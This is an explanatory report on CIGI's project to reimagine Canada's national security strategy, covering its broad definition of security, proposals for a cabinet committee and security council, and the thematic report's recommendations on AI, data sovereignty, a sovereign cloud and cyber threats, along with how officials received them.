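# CIGI's Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy project and emerging technology

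## The project, its main report and its definition of national security

Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy is a research project that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, began in the autumn of 2020. A national security strategy is a government document that states the threats a country faces, the interests it will protect and the means it will use. Canada's last one dated from 2004. CIGI gathered more than 250 people to think about a replacement and published ten thematic reports and, on 6 December 2021, a main report. The project covered subjects from pandemics to the Arctic, and treated artificial intelligence, data and dependence on foreign technology as security questions alongside older ones such as espionage and war.

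CIGI is independent and non-partisan, and has had support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry. Aaron Shull, CIGI's managing director and general counsel, and Wesley Wark, a senior fellow there, directed the project. The Canadian Global Affairs Institute (2022) introduced Wark on its podcast as an adjunct professor at the University of Ottawa. He had also served two terms on the prime minister's Advisory Council on National Security.

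### Why they thought a strategy was due

The attacks of 11 September 2001 shaped the 2004 policy, Public Safety Canada's *Securing an Open Society*, which put terrorism first among the dangers it listed. The policy also placed the rapid global spread of infectious disease alongside terrorism, a year after the SARS virus had reached Toronto, so a broader idea of security was not wholly new in 2021. But Canada had stopped regularly setting out that broader view in writing. Greg Fyffe (2021), in *Prepared*, the project's report on intelligence, counted only one attempt at a comprehensive review after 2001. Most of Canada's allies regularly publish an overview of all the dangers they see and the priorities that follow. Canada's security system had developed around terrorism when it had to respond to COVID-19.

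Several organizations in Ottawa would carry out a national security strategy. The Privy Council Office (PCO) is the department that advises the prime minister and cabinet. One of its senior officials, the National Security and Intelligence Advisor (NSIA), a post created in 2004, briefs the prime minister. According to the Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence*, the NSIA also coordinates work across foreign policy, defence, security and intelligence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service works mainly within Canada, under a 1984 statute. The Communications Security Establishment intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and since 2019 it has been allowed to carry out its own cyber operations. Canada shares intelligence with Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Fyffe pointed out that Canada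 is the only member with no agency devoted to running human sources abroad.

### How the project worked

CIGI split the subject into ten themes. Shull and Wark chose a leader for each, and a working group drawn from government, industry, universities and civil society met to discuss it. Advisers commented from particular angles, such as gender and human rights. Serving federal officials took part as "senior government liaisons" and contributed ideas to the discussions and the drafting. The theme leader then wrote the report and was solely responsible for it.

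Kent Roach, a law professor at the University of Toronto, drafted the first report, *Ensuring Democracy while Protecting Canadian National Security* (2021), after three workshops and revised it significantly in response to comments. The working group included a Federal Court judge, a director from the federal police, and campaigners from Amnesty International and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. The liaisons came from the Department of Justice and the Communications Security Establishment. For the third report, the liaisons were two senior assistant deputy ministers from Public Safety Canada. Its *Acknowledgements* carry the same disclaimer as Roach's, that taking part does not mean agreeing with the report in whole or in part.

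The figure of 250 is the number of people CIGI consulted, not the number of supporters. Shull and Wark did not ask the groups for consensus, so the theme leaders could make proposals that a department could never have endorsed, but this also meant that no department had promised to carry out any of them.

Roach's report was No. 1 in the series. No. 2, *Climate Change Impacts on Canadian National Security* (2021), includes a proposal to place climate specialists inside the intelligence system. No. 3, *Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade*, covered non-traditional threats and "human security", the idea that security policy should start from the safety of persons. No. 4, Bessma Momani's *International Security*, was published on 10 November 2021 and called for an independent foreign policy strategy in response to a more aggressive China and Russia. Fyffe's report on intelligence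 was No. 6, and the report on economic security was No. 8. No. 9, *Emerging Technologies, Game Changers and the Impact on National Security*, by Daniel Araya and Maithili Mavinkurve, was the source of most of the project's proposals on AI and data. The rest of the series included reports on cybersecurity and health security.

Shull presented the work at a security conference on 26 November 2021, ten days before the main report came out. The talk was published in 2022 as *Reimaging a Canadian National Security Strategy*.

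### Five threats and one definition

*Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy* (Shull and Wark 2021), the project's main report, which CIGI billed as a "cri de coeur", named five threats: a changed geopolitical environment with the rise of China at its core, pandemics, the security effects of climate change, uncontrolled technological change, and the undermining of economic security. Pandemics and climate change can threaten security without a hostile actor. Terrorism, which prompted the 2004 policy, does not have its own heading, though Fyffe included it in a longer list of dangers as a threat that persists and changes form.

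Shull and Wark's new definition of national security is broad enough to cover that list. Under it, national security "aims to protect Canada and its people from major threats", meaning those that "would undermine" the institutions and processes of Canadian democracy, the economy, the country's "social fabric and values", or "our interests". The Privy Council Office's *Correspondence from the Centre for International Governance Innovation* (2024), a memo to the prime minister that became public in August 2024, quotes the definition in full.

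The definition opens by stating a purpose without naming an agency, so a health department or an investment regulator can have a part in national security, as well as intelligence agencies and the police. They are to protect both the country and the people in it. Shull and Wark noted that geography does not limit the definition. A danger that begins on another continent counts if it does enough damage in Canada.

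The definition requires the damage to be "major" but sets no threshold for that word. "Would undermine" is a little stricter than the Government of Canada's earlier wording, which covered "threats that have the potential to undermine the security of the state or society", because potential alone is no longer enough. Like the earlier wording, the definition does not mention intent, so it can cover a virus or a flood.

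The four things the definition protects vary greatly in breadth. Democratic institutions and processes, such as elections, Parliament and the courts, are fairly easy to identify. The economy is much broader. Social fabric and values are harder to measure than either, and people disagree about what they are. "Our interests" is the broadest item. Officials at the Privy Council Office remarked that the definition ties national security to the national interest. Read literally, "our interests" makes the other three items unnecessary, since a working democracy and a sound economy are surely among Canada's interests.

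### A test case: the sale of an AI firm

Suppose a company with close ties to a foreign government offers to buy a Canadian firm of forty people whose AI software reads medical scans. The firm holds a few patents and has trained its software on the records of several hospitals. Is the sale a matter of national security?

The deal hardly threatens democratic institutions. It could do the economy some small harm, because if the buyer moves the patents and the engineers abroad, Canada loses whatever the firm might have become. But the firm has only forty people, and an official who applied the "major" test to this deal alone would probably allow it. The answer could change if the same buyer, or the same government behind several buyers, had bought twenty such firms. The definition leaves open whether to judge deals singly or together.

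The hospital records raise a separate concern. Public Safety Canada's *Economic-Based Threats to National Security* (2021), a government note from the February before the main report, treated trade, investment and research partnerships as routes by which hostile foreign actors could reach sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and Canadians' personal data. On that reasoning, the company's value matters less than what its owner could see. The phrases "its people" and "our interests" would both cover this concern, and "our interests" could also cover the wish to keep AI expertise in the country. An official could easily justify reviewing the deal under the 2021 wording, whereas the 2004 wording would have required an explanation of how the sale of a medical software firm might undermine the security of state or society. Blocking the deal would be as hard to justify as before, because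 the case would still depend entirely on meeting the "major" threshold.

The economic security report treats some risks as worth accepting and managing because they come with opportunities a trading country wants. A small firm may need foreign capital to grow, for example, and if officials blocked every such investment, they would harm the economy that they are meant to protect under the project's definition. The report also extends economic danger beyond theft and hostile takeovers to include broken supply chains, an energy shortage during the move away from fossil fuels, cyber attacks on connected infrastructure, the opening of the North, and the possible loss of access to the American market, which an ally could cause.

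### The proposed machinery

Shull and Wark wanted the government to start with a review of its own capabilities and laws. The review would set out options for changing how ministers and officials run national security, and would end in a published strategy, the first since 2004, covering present and expected threats and policy objectives. Fyffe wanted such reviews at regular intervals, but said a think tank could not conduct one because outsiders do not know in detail what the agencies can do. Fyffe also thought the committee of parliamentarians that reviews the agencies did not yet have the expertise to examine the whole system.

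The next proposal was a cabinet committee on national security chaired by the prime minister. Ministers already had an incident response group, but it met in emergencies. Wark called that group reactive and short-term in testimony to a House of Commons committee, available on openparliament.ca. Wark argued that a standing committee under the prime minister could look ahead to threats and improve the understanding of intelligence at the top of government, but did not expect it to solve the larger problem of public trust. Fyffe complained that governments kept dismantling and rebuilding the cabinet committees that dealt with intelligence, and asked for a permanent one.

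The main report also recommended a National Security Council, to bring information together for senior decision makers. Readers who go from one report to the other should watch the terms here, because Fyffe used "National Security Council" for the cabinet committee itself. Fyffe compared three foreign models:

- The British council fits Canada's cabinet system best, but it depends heavily on the prime minister's attention. If that fades, so does the council.
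- Australia's Office of National Intelligence, which manages the work of the agencies, relies less on the prime minister and needs a large expert staff.
- The American council has the staff and the mandate to support a president, in a constitution very unlike Canada's.

Fyffe leaned towards something like the British model and tried to guard against its weakness. A strong deputy chair could keep meetings on schedule when the prime minister was busy, and members could sometimes debate a question fully without the prime minister present. The council's main job would be to anticipate crises.

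Shull and Wark proposed setting down the NSIA's coordinating role in law. Fyffe went further and proposed confirming the post itself by statute, with a term of about five years. The proposals addressed the post's weak authority and quick turnover, since an adviser who leaves after a year or two cannot see a complicated reform through. Fyffe also asked whether one person could coordinate the agencies, brief the prime minister on intelligence and recommend policy, since an adviser who argues for a policy has a reason to favour the intelligence that supports it. Neither proposal resolves a drawback of fixed terms, which is that a new prime minister could inherit a close adviser whom a predecessor had picked.

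Shull and Wark proposed several expert advisory councils on different subjects because Canadian security officials mostly consulted one another. People from universities and companies contribute far more to intelligence work in Britain and the United States than in Canada. Shull and Wark also wanted closer ties with Canadian technology firms so that officials would understand what new tools can do. Fyffe agreed that outside advice was needed but warned that enthusiasm for such councils fades quickly unless they add something. Fyffe suggested a Joint Strategic Warning Committee of intelligence professionals and outside experts, which would give its forecasts to the council.

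Finally, Fyffe and the main report both called for updating the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's governing statute, which predates the internet as most people know it. Fyffe identified one gap in the act, which lets the service collect intelligence abroad about threats to Canada but, under section 16, bars it from collecting other foreign intelligence outside the country, for instance on a negotiation in which Canada's interests differ from its allies'. Fyffe would have allowed such collection case by case, with safeguards like those that already apply inside Canada: a written request from the foreign or defence minister and the written consent of the minister responsible for the service. The intelligence agencies were divided on the idea.

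Some of Fyffe's contributions are more modest than new councils and statutes, and perhaps more practical. Canada spends heavily on gathering intelligence but may not employ enough analysts to interpret it. The agencies had no common platform for intelligence from open sources, such as social media and commercial satellite images. Fyffe also asked for a contingency plan in case American politics disrupted the flow of intelligence from Washington, because Canada could not afford to replace that intelligence.

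### Is the definition too broad?

One of the project's own reports contains the sharpest objection to a wide definition of security. Roach accepted that climate change, disease and digital threats are real, but warned that together they tempt governments to treat nearly everything as a security issue. Once officials call a social problem a security problem, the police and intelligence agencies gain a say in it, and the people affected may come to fear the help they are offered. Roach noted that Canadian security agencies had watched Idle No More, an Indigenous protest movement, and that Alberta had held an inquiry into foreign money behind campaigns against its energy industry. If security includes the economy, a pipeline blockade starts to look like a threat to the nation. Roach also feared that a wide definition would give every political party more chances to accuse the others of being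 soft on security.

Others object that a broad definition loses focus. In *Economic Security Equals National Security*, Dan Stanton (2025) considered whether American tariffs belonged under national security, and argued that calling every threat to the nation a security threat dilutes the term and harms preparedness. An earlier proposal from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, shows what a narrower strategy might look like. The institute named three kinds of danger as the most important: physical attack or coercion, subversion from within, and the erosion of the beliefs and practices that give a state its character. It also said a strategy should separate the important from the less important. The third kind of danger, though, can be stretched about as far as Shull and Wark's "social fabric and values".

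The project answers that the threats are in fact this broad. *Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade* argues that the dangers Canadians face where they live and work are more than a few agencies can manage alone, however well led, and that the response should draw on business, universities and civil society. On this view, a broad definition involves more of society in security policy without necessarily extending the security agencies' reach into society. Shull and Wark limited the definition to "major" threats and left policy objectives to the strategy that the review would publish.

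This answers the complaint about focus better than it answers Roach's. A definition does not have to rank threats if a strategy does so later, and a committee of ministers under the prime minister could reasonably decide that a pandemic reserve matters more this year than a screening rule for AI firms. Roach worried about what the state may do once a subject is labelled a national security matter, and the definition excludes no subject, so peaceful protest, for example, has no exemption. He looked for the safeguard in review bodies whose reach matches that of the agencies, and pointed out in 2021 that some of the security work of Canada's border agency still had no complaints process.

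## What the reports proposed on AI, data, cyber threats and technological sovereignty

Thematic report No. 9, *Emerging Technologies, Game Changers and the Impact on National Security*, by Araya and Mavinkurve, made the project's main case for treating data as a security matter. Araya is a CIGI senior fellow who works on AI policy. Mavinkurve is an engineer who co-founded Sightline Innovation, which makes software for governing and sharing data. The officials who joined the discussions included the chief research officer of the Communications Security Establishment. The report has a 2022 copyright, but its newest sources date from November 2021, and it describes AI as it was that year.

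Araya and Mavinkurve wrote about "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), meaning technologies that are new in kind, grow fast, affect many parts of life and have uncertain results. They listed nine groups, including AI, quantum computing, blockchain, biotechnology, batteries and satellites. Companies do most of the research, so a government that wants to use or control these technologies has to deal with industry. Canada had usually waited to see how a technology turned out, and Araya and Mavinkurve doubted it could keep doing so.

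### Why data comes first

Araya and Mavinkurve argued that because developers train AI systems on large amounts of data, whoever holds the data has an advantage. They also called data the basis of EDTs in general, a description that fits AI and connected sensors well but batteries poorly. They noted that intangible assets, such as patents and trademarks, had risen from 16 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1976 to almost 90 per cent. However, much of that share consists of legal rights over inventions and names rather than data.

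Araya and Mavinkurve concluded that Canada should treat data as a national asset, much like its natural resources. The government would recognize that data has financial value, open some of it to innovators as a public utility, restrict access to some on security grounds, and hold companies that collect it to security rules. Opening data and restricting it will conflict whenever data is both useful and sensitive, as health data usually is. They complained that the provinces and territories could not share health information quickly enough during the pandemic.

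The comparison with natural resources is limited because copying data, unlike pumping oil, doesn't reduce the supply. Araya and Mavinkurve gave the example of 23andMe, an American home genetic testing company then worth US$3.2 billion. Canadians were sending it their genetic data with little or no public oversight. Canada may lose the profit from that data and any say over who sees the results.

Private firms own almost all of Canada's digital infrastructure, and American firms dominate its cloud services. The chapter *Data as the Basis for National Security* includes an estimate that 92 per cent of the Western world's data is stored in the United States. Two American laws, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the CLOUD Act, let the US government make American companies hand over Canadian data without telling Canadian authorities. Araya and Mavinkurve also worried about a digital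 blockade, in which a foreign government would cut Canada off from data or services it needs, perhaps to extract a concession. An ally under attack might do the same to protect itself.

Araya and Mavinkurve wanted the government to consider Canada's control over every link in the data supply chain: the hardware and cloud services that store data, the networks that carry it, and the software that processes it and controls who can open it. They used "sovereignty" loosely, to mean in one place that a country's laws apply to the data collected there, and in another that someone has authority over who can use the data. They also approved of a European definition that gives control to the person or company that owns the data. A hospital could have that kind of control even if the Canadian state had very little.

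### An illustration: one health record

Suppose a hospital in Halifax scans a patient's lungs and stores the result with a cloud service whose servers are in Montreal, a location it chose to keep the record in Canada.

The cloud company, however, has its head office in the United States. American authorities can order it to produce the record because it controls the data, wherever the server is. According to a special report in the Balsillie Papers (2026), the company would have to comply whatever its contract with the hospital promised. The Government of Canada's 2018 white paper *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud*, which Araya and Mavinkurve quoted, had already warned that Canada would lack full sovereignty over its data as long as its cloud providers were subject to foreign law. Montreal is still a sensible location for the server, since Canadian law applies there too and a border dispute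 is less likely to cut the hospital off.

A specialist in Vancouver then opens the scan. The file may well pass through the United States on the way, because networks often route traffic between two Canadian cities through American servers, a pattern researchers call the "boomerang effect". Encrypting the file would stop most eavesdroppers from reading it, but would not help if someone shut down the American part of the route.

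To view the scan, the specialist needs a program that the hospital licenses from a foreign company. The program checks passwords on that company's servers. If the company suspends the licence, by choice or on its government's orders, the record is still safe in Montreal but nobody can open it. An AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the scan might send the file to another foreign computer.

Moving the record to a Canadian-owned data centre would change only the storage link, and perhaps not completely. The report in the Balsillie Papers named Rogers, BCE and TELUS, Canada's largest telecommunications companies, among the firms whose American connections expose them to the CLOUD Act. The hospital could instead encrypt the record and keep the only key, leaving the cloud company nothing readable to hand over. The hospital would then control the record whoever owned the data centre, but this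 becomes awkward when the company's software has to read the file to process it.

The danger may also be small in ordinary circumstances. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, an update from the Canadian law firm Osler, described the level of disclosure of business customers' content stored outside the United States as very low, and recommended weighing the risks and costs case by case. Araya and Mavinkurve were thinking more of extreme situations, and the number of routine requests is weak evidence about those.

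### A sovereign cloud and shared data

A sovereign cloud is one of the thirteen headings in the *Policy Proposals* chapter of report No. 9. It would consist of Canadian providers that governments and companies could choose for sensitive data, and would include satellite internet from firms such as Telesat. Araya and Mavinkurve wrote that promoting this cloud need not mean forced data localization, a legal duty to keep data inside a country. Customers with less sensitive data could stay with an American provider.

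Earlier in the report, however, Araya and Mavinkurve wanted Canada to require certain critical industries to store, route and process sensitive data at home, which is forced localization for some data. This could be consistent with the later passage if it applied to only a few industries, but they did not list them. They also wanted domestic internet traffic to stay in Canada and set no limit on that requirement.

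Araya and Mavinkurve also proposed a national data infrastructure that would let public bodies and companies exchange data without storing it centrally. Each holder would keep its own data and connect to the others through common standards, so that someone who broke into one system would not get everything. Ottawa would set federal standards and agree on a framework with the provinces and territories. They looked to Gaia-X, a European project to develop common requirements for sharing data, and to Estonia, where most public services are digital, though they conceded that Estonia is a small unitary state of 1.3 million people. They also put great faith in blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, which they believed records transactions without error. But a blockchain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so someone still has to check the data before it is entered.

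Their praise for Innovate Cities in a footnote should be treated with some caution. The non-profit was building a data trust, an organization that manages data on behalf of others. The Logic's *Smart cities non-profit launching data trust, tech platform to promote Canadian firms* listed Sightline, Mavinkurve's company, among the non-profit's members. Mavinkurve's biography at the front of report No. 9 gives her position at Sightline, but the footnote doesn't mention the connection.

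Araya and Mavinkurve also wanted to widen the definition of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, to cover software, hardware and space systems. They wanted the government to explicitly include cloud and data-sharing services in particular industries. They did not specify what duties a cloud company would then have, such as reporting attacks or submitting to inspections, and without such duties the wider definition would change little.

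The federal chief technology officer would have a stronger mandate and a cross-departmental unit for EDTs. Each department can currently choose technology with its own needs in mind. The officer would oversee how every department selects, buys and installs technology, and security officials would work with the officer's staff on the risks. In the hospital example, this would help only with federal systems, since the provinces run hospitals.

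### Public money and expertise

Several proposals would use federal spending to build up Canadian firms. Through direct procurement, governments would buy more cloud services, cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and quantum technology from domestic suppliers. Araya and Mavinkurve took their figures from the Canadian Association of Defence and Security Industries (CADSI). Foreign suppliers received 60 per cent of the defence department's purchases, and 94 per cent in information and communications technology (ICT) security. Across the federal government, large foreign suppliers provided about 90 per cent of cyber technology, although Canadian cyber firms were exporting more than $1 billion a year.

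The companies that CADSI represents would gain from a change in purchasing. The association acknowledged this in *From Bullets to Bytes*, the 2019 report behind the figures, and described its conclusions as weighted towards domestic firms. The percentages measure where the money went, not how well the products worked, and a Canadian base might be safer with a good British product than with a mediocre Canadian one. CADSI (2019) may have made a better argument when it released the report and warned that military procurement was too slow for cyber defence.

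Araya and Mavinkurve supported a Canada Advanced Research Projects Agency (CARPA), which the Liberals had already promised, modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funds ambitious, high-risk research. CARPA would work between government and industry in a few fields where a breakthrough could matter most, and would fund research before there was a product to sell. To help young companies grow, Araya and Mavinkurve also suggested a public investment fund similar to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that the Central Intelligence Agency developed to invest in start-ups with technology useful to American intelligence. Start-up programmes such as Ontario's Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst could help the government find these companies.

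A new data academy would teach security staff about AI, data, cyber threats and quantum technology. It could be part of the Canada School of Public Service or separate, and industry experts would help with the training. The security agencies would also adopt a data strategy. The American defence department published one in 2020 whose topics included data ethics, access to data and data for training AI.

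The remaining proposals are more general: keep skilled people in Canada and attract others from abroad, partner with smaller firms, work on international rules through the United Nations, and educate the public about personal data.

### AI as it looked in 2021

Araya and Mavinkurve expected AI to change the speed and scope of war within a decade. They cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which fairly cheap drones overwhelmed conventional weapons, and noted that some Chinese military analysts predicted battles would become so fast that machines would replace most human operators. They thought no country would have a monopoly on military AI, because companies were leading its development and researchers cooperated across borders.

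This is hard to reconcile with their fears about the cloud. If advanced AI depends on huge data centres owned by a handful of American firms, knowledge of AI can spread while the ability to run it stays concentrated. They wrote in a footnote that a national data infrastructure would need enough computing power, but they did not develop the point into a proposal.

Araya and Mavinkurve relied on other people's forecasts of AI's effect on work. PricewaterhouseCoopers had estimated that automation could take over as much as a third of all jobs by the early 2030s. The World Economic Forum had expected that, across 26 countries, 85 million jobs would disappear by 2025 and 97 million new ones would appear. Araya and Mavinkurve also wanted regulation to deal with biased algorithms, cyber espionage and threats to privacy.

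Araya and Mavinkurve noticed that national security systems were exempt from the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, under which departments are supposed to reduce the risks of automated decisions and make them accurate, consistent and explainable. They treated the exemption mainly as a gap in planning, because it left security leaders without guidance on how to use AI, and they proposed the data strategy to fill it. The strategy would not necessarily help a traveller whom an agency's software wrongly marked as dangerous. To do that, it would also have to restore the directive's safeguards.

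Report No. 9 covers AI that sorts data, guides drones and supports decisions. It does not mention chatbots or large language models, which can write text and computer code on request, or propose testing powerful AI models before their release. Such omissions were common at the time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security* (Araya and King 2022), a CIGI paper from outside the project, reported broad agreement among experts that general AI was many decades away, a description of expert opinion that few people would give now.

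### Cyber threats

Araya and Mavinkurve worried about cyber attacks partly because they are cheap. A conventional war takes money and long preparation, but a small group with little more than personal computers could attack a power grid or a water system. In 2018 the Communications Security Establishment reported that it was blocking well over a billion malicious actions against federal systems every day. That figure does not measure how many of the attempts could have done serious damage. Attackers had also got into the defence department's networks several times in the previous decade.

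Thematic report No. 3, *Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade*, focuses more on who would be harmed. Threats through cyberspace, data systems and satellites can reach remote communities as easily as cities, and could surprise the country as badly as COVID-19 did. For instance, a northern town with a single internet connection might lose access to banking and medical appointments at the same time.

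According to the same report, Canada invested little in this area compared with Britain, France and Sweden. That comparison uses sources from 2011 to 2019, so it describes the years before the project better than the project's own time. Low spending could also make it harder to attract specialists, leaving Canada with fewer people able to notice what it was missing. The report recommends more investment, and closer work with allies to get early warning of attacks.

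*Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade* also calls for more openness. Authoritarian governments can attack without answering to a free press or an opposition, and the paper proposes that Canada make use of the fact that it has both. Parliament reviews many security laws every three or five years, and could invite provincial cybersecurity officials and others from outside Ottawa to take part. Security agencies would keep operational secrets but explain the threats and their purposes more fully. People might then support countermeasures they would otherwise distrust.

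### Costs, priorities and the case for a Canadian cloud

Report No. 9 has no cost estimates for its thirteen proposals. A data academy might need a modest budget, while a cloud industry able to compete with Amazon or Microsoft could need many billions of dollars. The executive summary highlights the first five proposals, which cover data as a national asset, data governance, the sovereign cloud, data infrastructure and the chief technology officer. Araya and Mavinkurve gave no timetable and no reason for putting these five first, so a minister who could fund only two or three proposals would have to decide which should come first without the report's help.

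A trade dispute could add to the cost. Canada later began a Sovereign Cloud Initiative, which the law professor Michael Geist (2026) found listed in a US government report on trade barriers. Geist regards the initiative as a direct response to the reach of the CLOUD Act, and he criticized Washington for equating security measures with protectionism. Araya and Mavinkurve did not consider that the United States might retaliate.

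Zhang (2026), in *From Sovereignty to Control*, argued that Canadian cloud policy confuses security with industrial policy, and that strict rules make sense only for defence, intelligence and a small number of very sensitive government systems. Zhang considers who can get into a system, and on what conditions, more important than who owns it. Health records support this point, since an encryption key held by the hospital may protect them better than Canadian ownership of the system would. Controlling access is less effective against a digital blockade. A hospital that held the only key could still lose the service, and would then need another provider ready to take over.

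In a footnote, Araya and Mavinkurve asked whether Canada should create its own equivalents of the big foreign cloud companies or write rules that let existing Canadian firms compete on more equal terms. Fairer rules would cost the government much less, and might be enough if the main problem is that foreign giants keep local firms out of the market. But customers could still choose the American companies, and Canada would then be as dependent as before. If the aim is to keep hospitals and federal departments running through a blockade, the government needs at least some Canadian capacity in place beforehand, even if it costs more than customers would pay.

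## How the recommendations reached the federal government

The Privy Council Office's *Memorandum for the Prime Minister* (2024), which quotes CIGI's definition of national security, is the best evidence that the project reached the top of the government. Jody Thomas, then the NSIA, signed it and copied it to Janice Charette, the head of the public service. The memo is undated, but it mentions a report from May 2022, so Thomas cannot have sent it to Justin Trudeau before that month. A federal inquiry into foreign interference released the memo on 12 August 2024.

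Trudeau had received the main report, with a letter from Shull and Wark, in March 2022, about three months after its publication. The officials who drafted the memo picked out the proposals for a review of capabilities and laws, a cabinet committee, a National Security Council, and a legally mandated coordinating role for the NSIA. Putting that role in law would have strengthened Thomas's own position. The officials also noted CIGI's calls to update the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and to share more intelligence.

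They wrote that "a number of" the recommendations deserved more consideration, but did not list them. They commented most favourably on the cabinet committee. They warned that it would mean a larger change in how the government was organized, but believed a fair number of experts thought it would benefit Canada.

Other ideas matched work already under way. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service wanted a new statute, and Trudeau had stressed intelligence sharing in letters to the public safety and justice ministers. The Privy Council Office was working with several agencies to modernize their legal powers. A coming review of a 2019 security law would cover the statutes of both main intelligence agencies, and officials were preparing a cabinet paper on hostile acts by foreign states.

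Officials at the Privy Council Office said that CIGI's recommendations "reflect ongoing discussions" among people who work in security and intelligence. Some of those people had joined CIGI's working groups, so an idea could have started in a department, gone into a CIGI report and come back to the government as outside advice. This makes it hard to credit CIGI with later changes.

In the memo, Thomas asked Trudeau only to sign a reply to Shull and Wark that would show the government's commitment to national security and to public discussion of it. Thomas did not ask him to accept or reject any recommendation. The inquiry's release contains neither the draft reply nor CIGI's letter, and there is no known public record of Trudeau signing or sending the reply.

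### What the memo left out

In their memo for the prime minister, the officials listed technological change among the threats CIGI had identified, but passed on none of the project's proposals on AI, data or a sovereign cloud.

One likely reason is that the officials were summarizing the main report, while most of the technology proposals were in report No. 9. In the main report, Shull and Wark called for a "sovereign, made-in-Canada response" to all five threats, but the memo does not use the phrase. The officials also worked in the Privy Council Office's security and intelligence branch and compared CIGI's ideas with their own current work, which was mostly about agencies' powers and cabinet committees. Other departments are largely responsible for buying cloud services and setting data standards.

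Those departments may have learned of the technology proposals in other ways. For example, the chief research officer of the Communications Security Establishment joined the discussions for report No. 9 and could have told colleagues about it. Only one memo is public, which isn't enough to conclude that nobody in the government read the technology proposals.

### The University of Ottawa task force

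A task force at the University of Ottawa produced *A National Security Strategy for the 2020s* (Rigby and Juneau 2022) in May 2022. Vincent Rigby and Thomas Juneau directed the group of eleven people, nearly all of them former senior officials. Rigby had been the NSIA until September 2021, and three members had held the same post or its predecessor. Juneau, a professor at the university, had been a policy officer at the defence department.

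They wrote after Russia invaded Ukraine and protesters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings in early 2022. They too wanted a broader idea of security than the Cold War one, but worried more than Shull and Wark about making it too broad. They warned that treating everything as a security matter would lead to "national security imperialism", with security driving all government policy. They also pointed out that calling something a security matter allows the federal government to use intrusive powers, a concern Roach had raised in the CIGI series.

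Their definition covers threats to Canada's people, democratic values and institutions, economy, society and sovereignty "on a scale that demands a national response". Successful hacks of the main banks would qualify, but a break-in to one home computer would not. A problem can also grow into a security threat, as Rigby and Juneau thought COVID-19 did when its damage spread.

"Sovereignty" is narrower than CIGI's "our interests", but the test of scale leaves about as much room for interpretation as CIGI's "major", because Rigby and Juneau set no threshold and left officials to judge case by case. An official deciding on the sale of a forty-person AI firm would have the same difficulty under either definition.

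Rigby and Juneau also chose their threats more selectively, at least in principle. They left out dangers that were neither especially severe nor new, and those that needed no change in policy. They treated pandemics and climate change, which had separate headings in CIGI's list, as health and environmental problems that affect security only past a certain point. But they gave violent extremism and organized crime a heading, which CIGI had not done, so their final list was not much shorter. They also warned that the United States could become "a source of threat and instability", especially if Donald Trump or someone similar won in 2024.

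Rigby and Juneau's section on new technologies takes up about a page. They argued that AI and quantum computing made hostile states and criminals more dangerous, and criticized the Canadian debate for dealing mostly with the Chinese company Huawei and its 5G equipment. They warned that Canadian researchers who worked with Chinese partners on AI or genomics might be helping China's military without knowing it. Rigby and Juneau wanted to ban Huawei from 5G networks and give companies at most a year to replace its equipment. They also proposed minimum standards of cyber defence for critical infrastructure, and security clearances for some people in companies and universities so that officials could warn them about specific threats.

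The task force proposed a cloud, but for a different purpose from Araya and Mavinkurve's. It would be a top-secret system in which federal departments stored and shared information, with each department managing what it uploaded, and was meant to replace a clumsy patchwork of systems. The task force did not discuss who should own the servers or which country's laws would apply to them, nor did it take up the idea of data as a national asset.

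The two reports agreed most on how to run national security. Rigby and Juneau called for a public review, a new strategy updated every five years, a cabinet-level body under the prime minister, a clearer role for the NSIA and an outside advisory group. Unlike Fyffe, they preferred to leave intelligence briefing and policy advice with one person, though they admitted a tension between the two jobs and wanted more staff for the post.

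### How independent were the two reports?

Thomas's officials emphasized this agreement, writing that the same ideas had appeared in "two separate, independent reports". They took this as a sign of some consensus among experts.

CIGI's project and the Ottawa task force had members in common. Richard Fadden and Ward Elcock, both former directors of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, sat on the task force, and *Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade*, CIGI's third thematic report, names them as working group members. Mike MacDonald, then the assistant secretary for security and intelligence at the Privy Council Office, was one of that report's government liaisons. His branch later drafted the memo, although he may have left by then. The memo mentions that serving officials took part in CIGI's project, but not that the project shared members with the task force.

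Still, two of eleven members could hardly have decided what the task force recommended. CIGI did not ask its working groups to endorse the reports, and the task force's members agreed only in general with their own report. The memo names Margaret Bloodworth and Morris Rosenberg as examples of the experts behind the Ottawa report, and neither is on the list for CIGI's third report. The cabinet body was also a fairly obvious idea. According to Rigby and Juneau, Canada was the only country in either the Five Eyes or the G7 without a national security body led by its prime minister or president, so two groups that looked abroad could easily have reached the same conclusion.

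The agreement is good evidence that experienced security officials wanted these changes, but weaker evidence that the changes would work, because many of them had spent their careers in the same few departments and may have shared the same blind spots. Neither report's set of proposals was tested on people who had never worked with the agencies. CIGI's other working groups included critics of the agencies, but no objections from them appear in the memo.

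### Business and public events

In 2023, the Business Council of Canada, which represents the heads of large companies, called for a strategy with economic security as a central pillar. Its *Canada requires an integrated national security strategy* cites the main report, by Shull and Wark, twice, both times alongside the Ottawa report. One citation supports a passage on growing rivalry between states, and the other supports the claim that military and political power now depends on economic growth and new technology.

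The Business Council of Canada used the two reports to describe the problem and drew its own proposals largely from consultations with business leaders, security experts and former officials. It wanted a law that would let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service warn companies about attacks against them, government support for risky research in new technologies, and an alliance against trade coercion that it called a "NATO for trade". The support for research resembles CIGI's proposed research agency, but the council did not cite CIGI for it. The council also cited a speech that Rigby, then the national security and intelligence advisor, gave to CIGI in June 2021.

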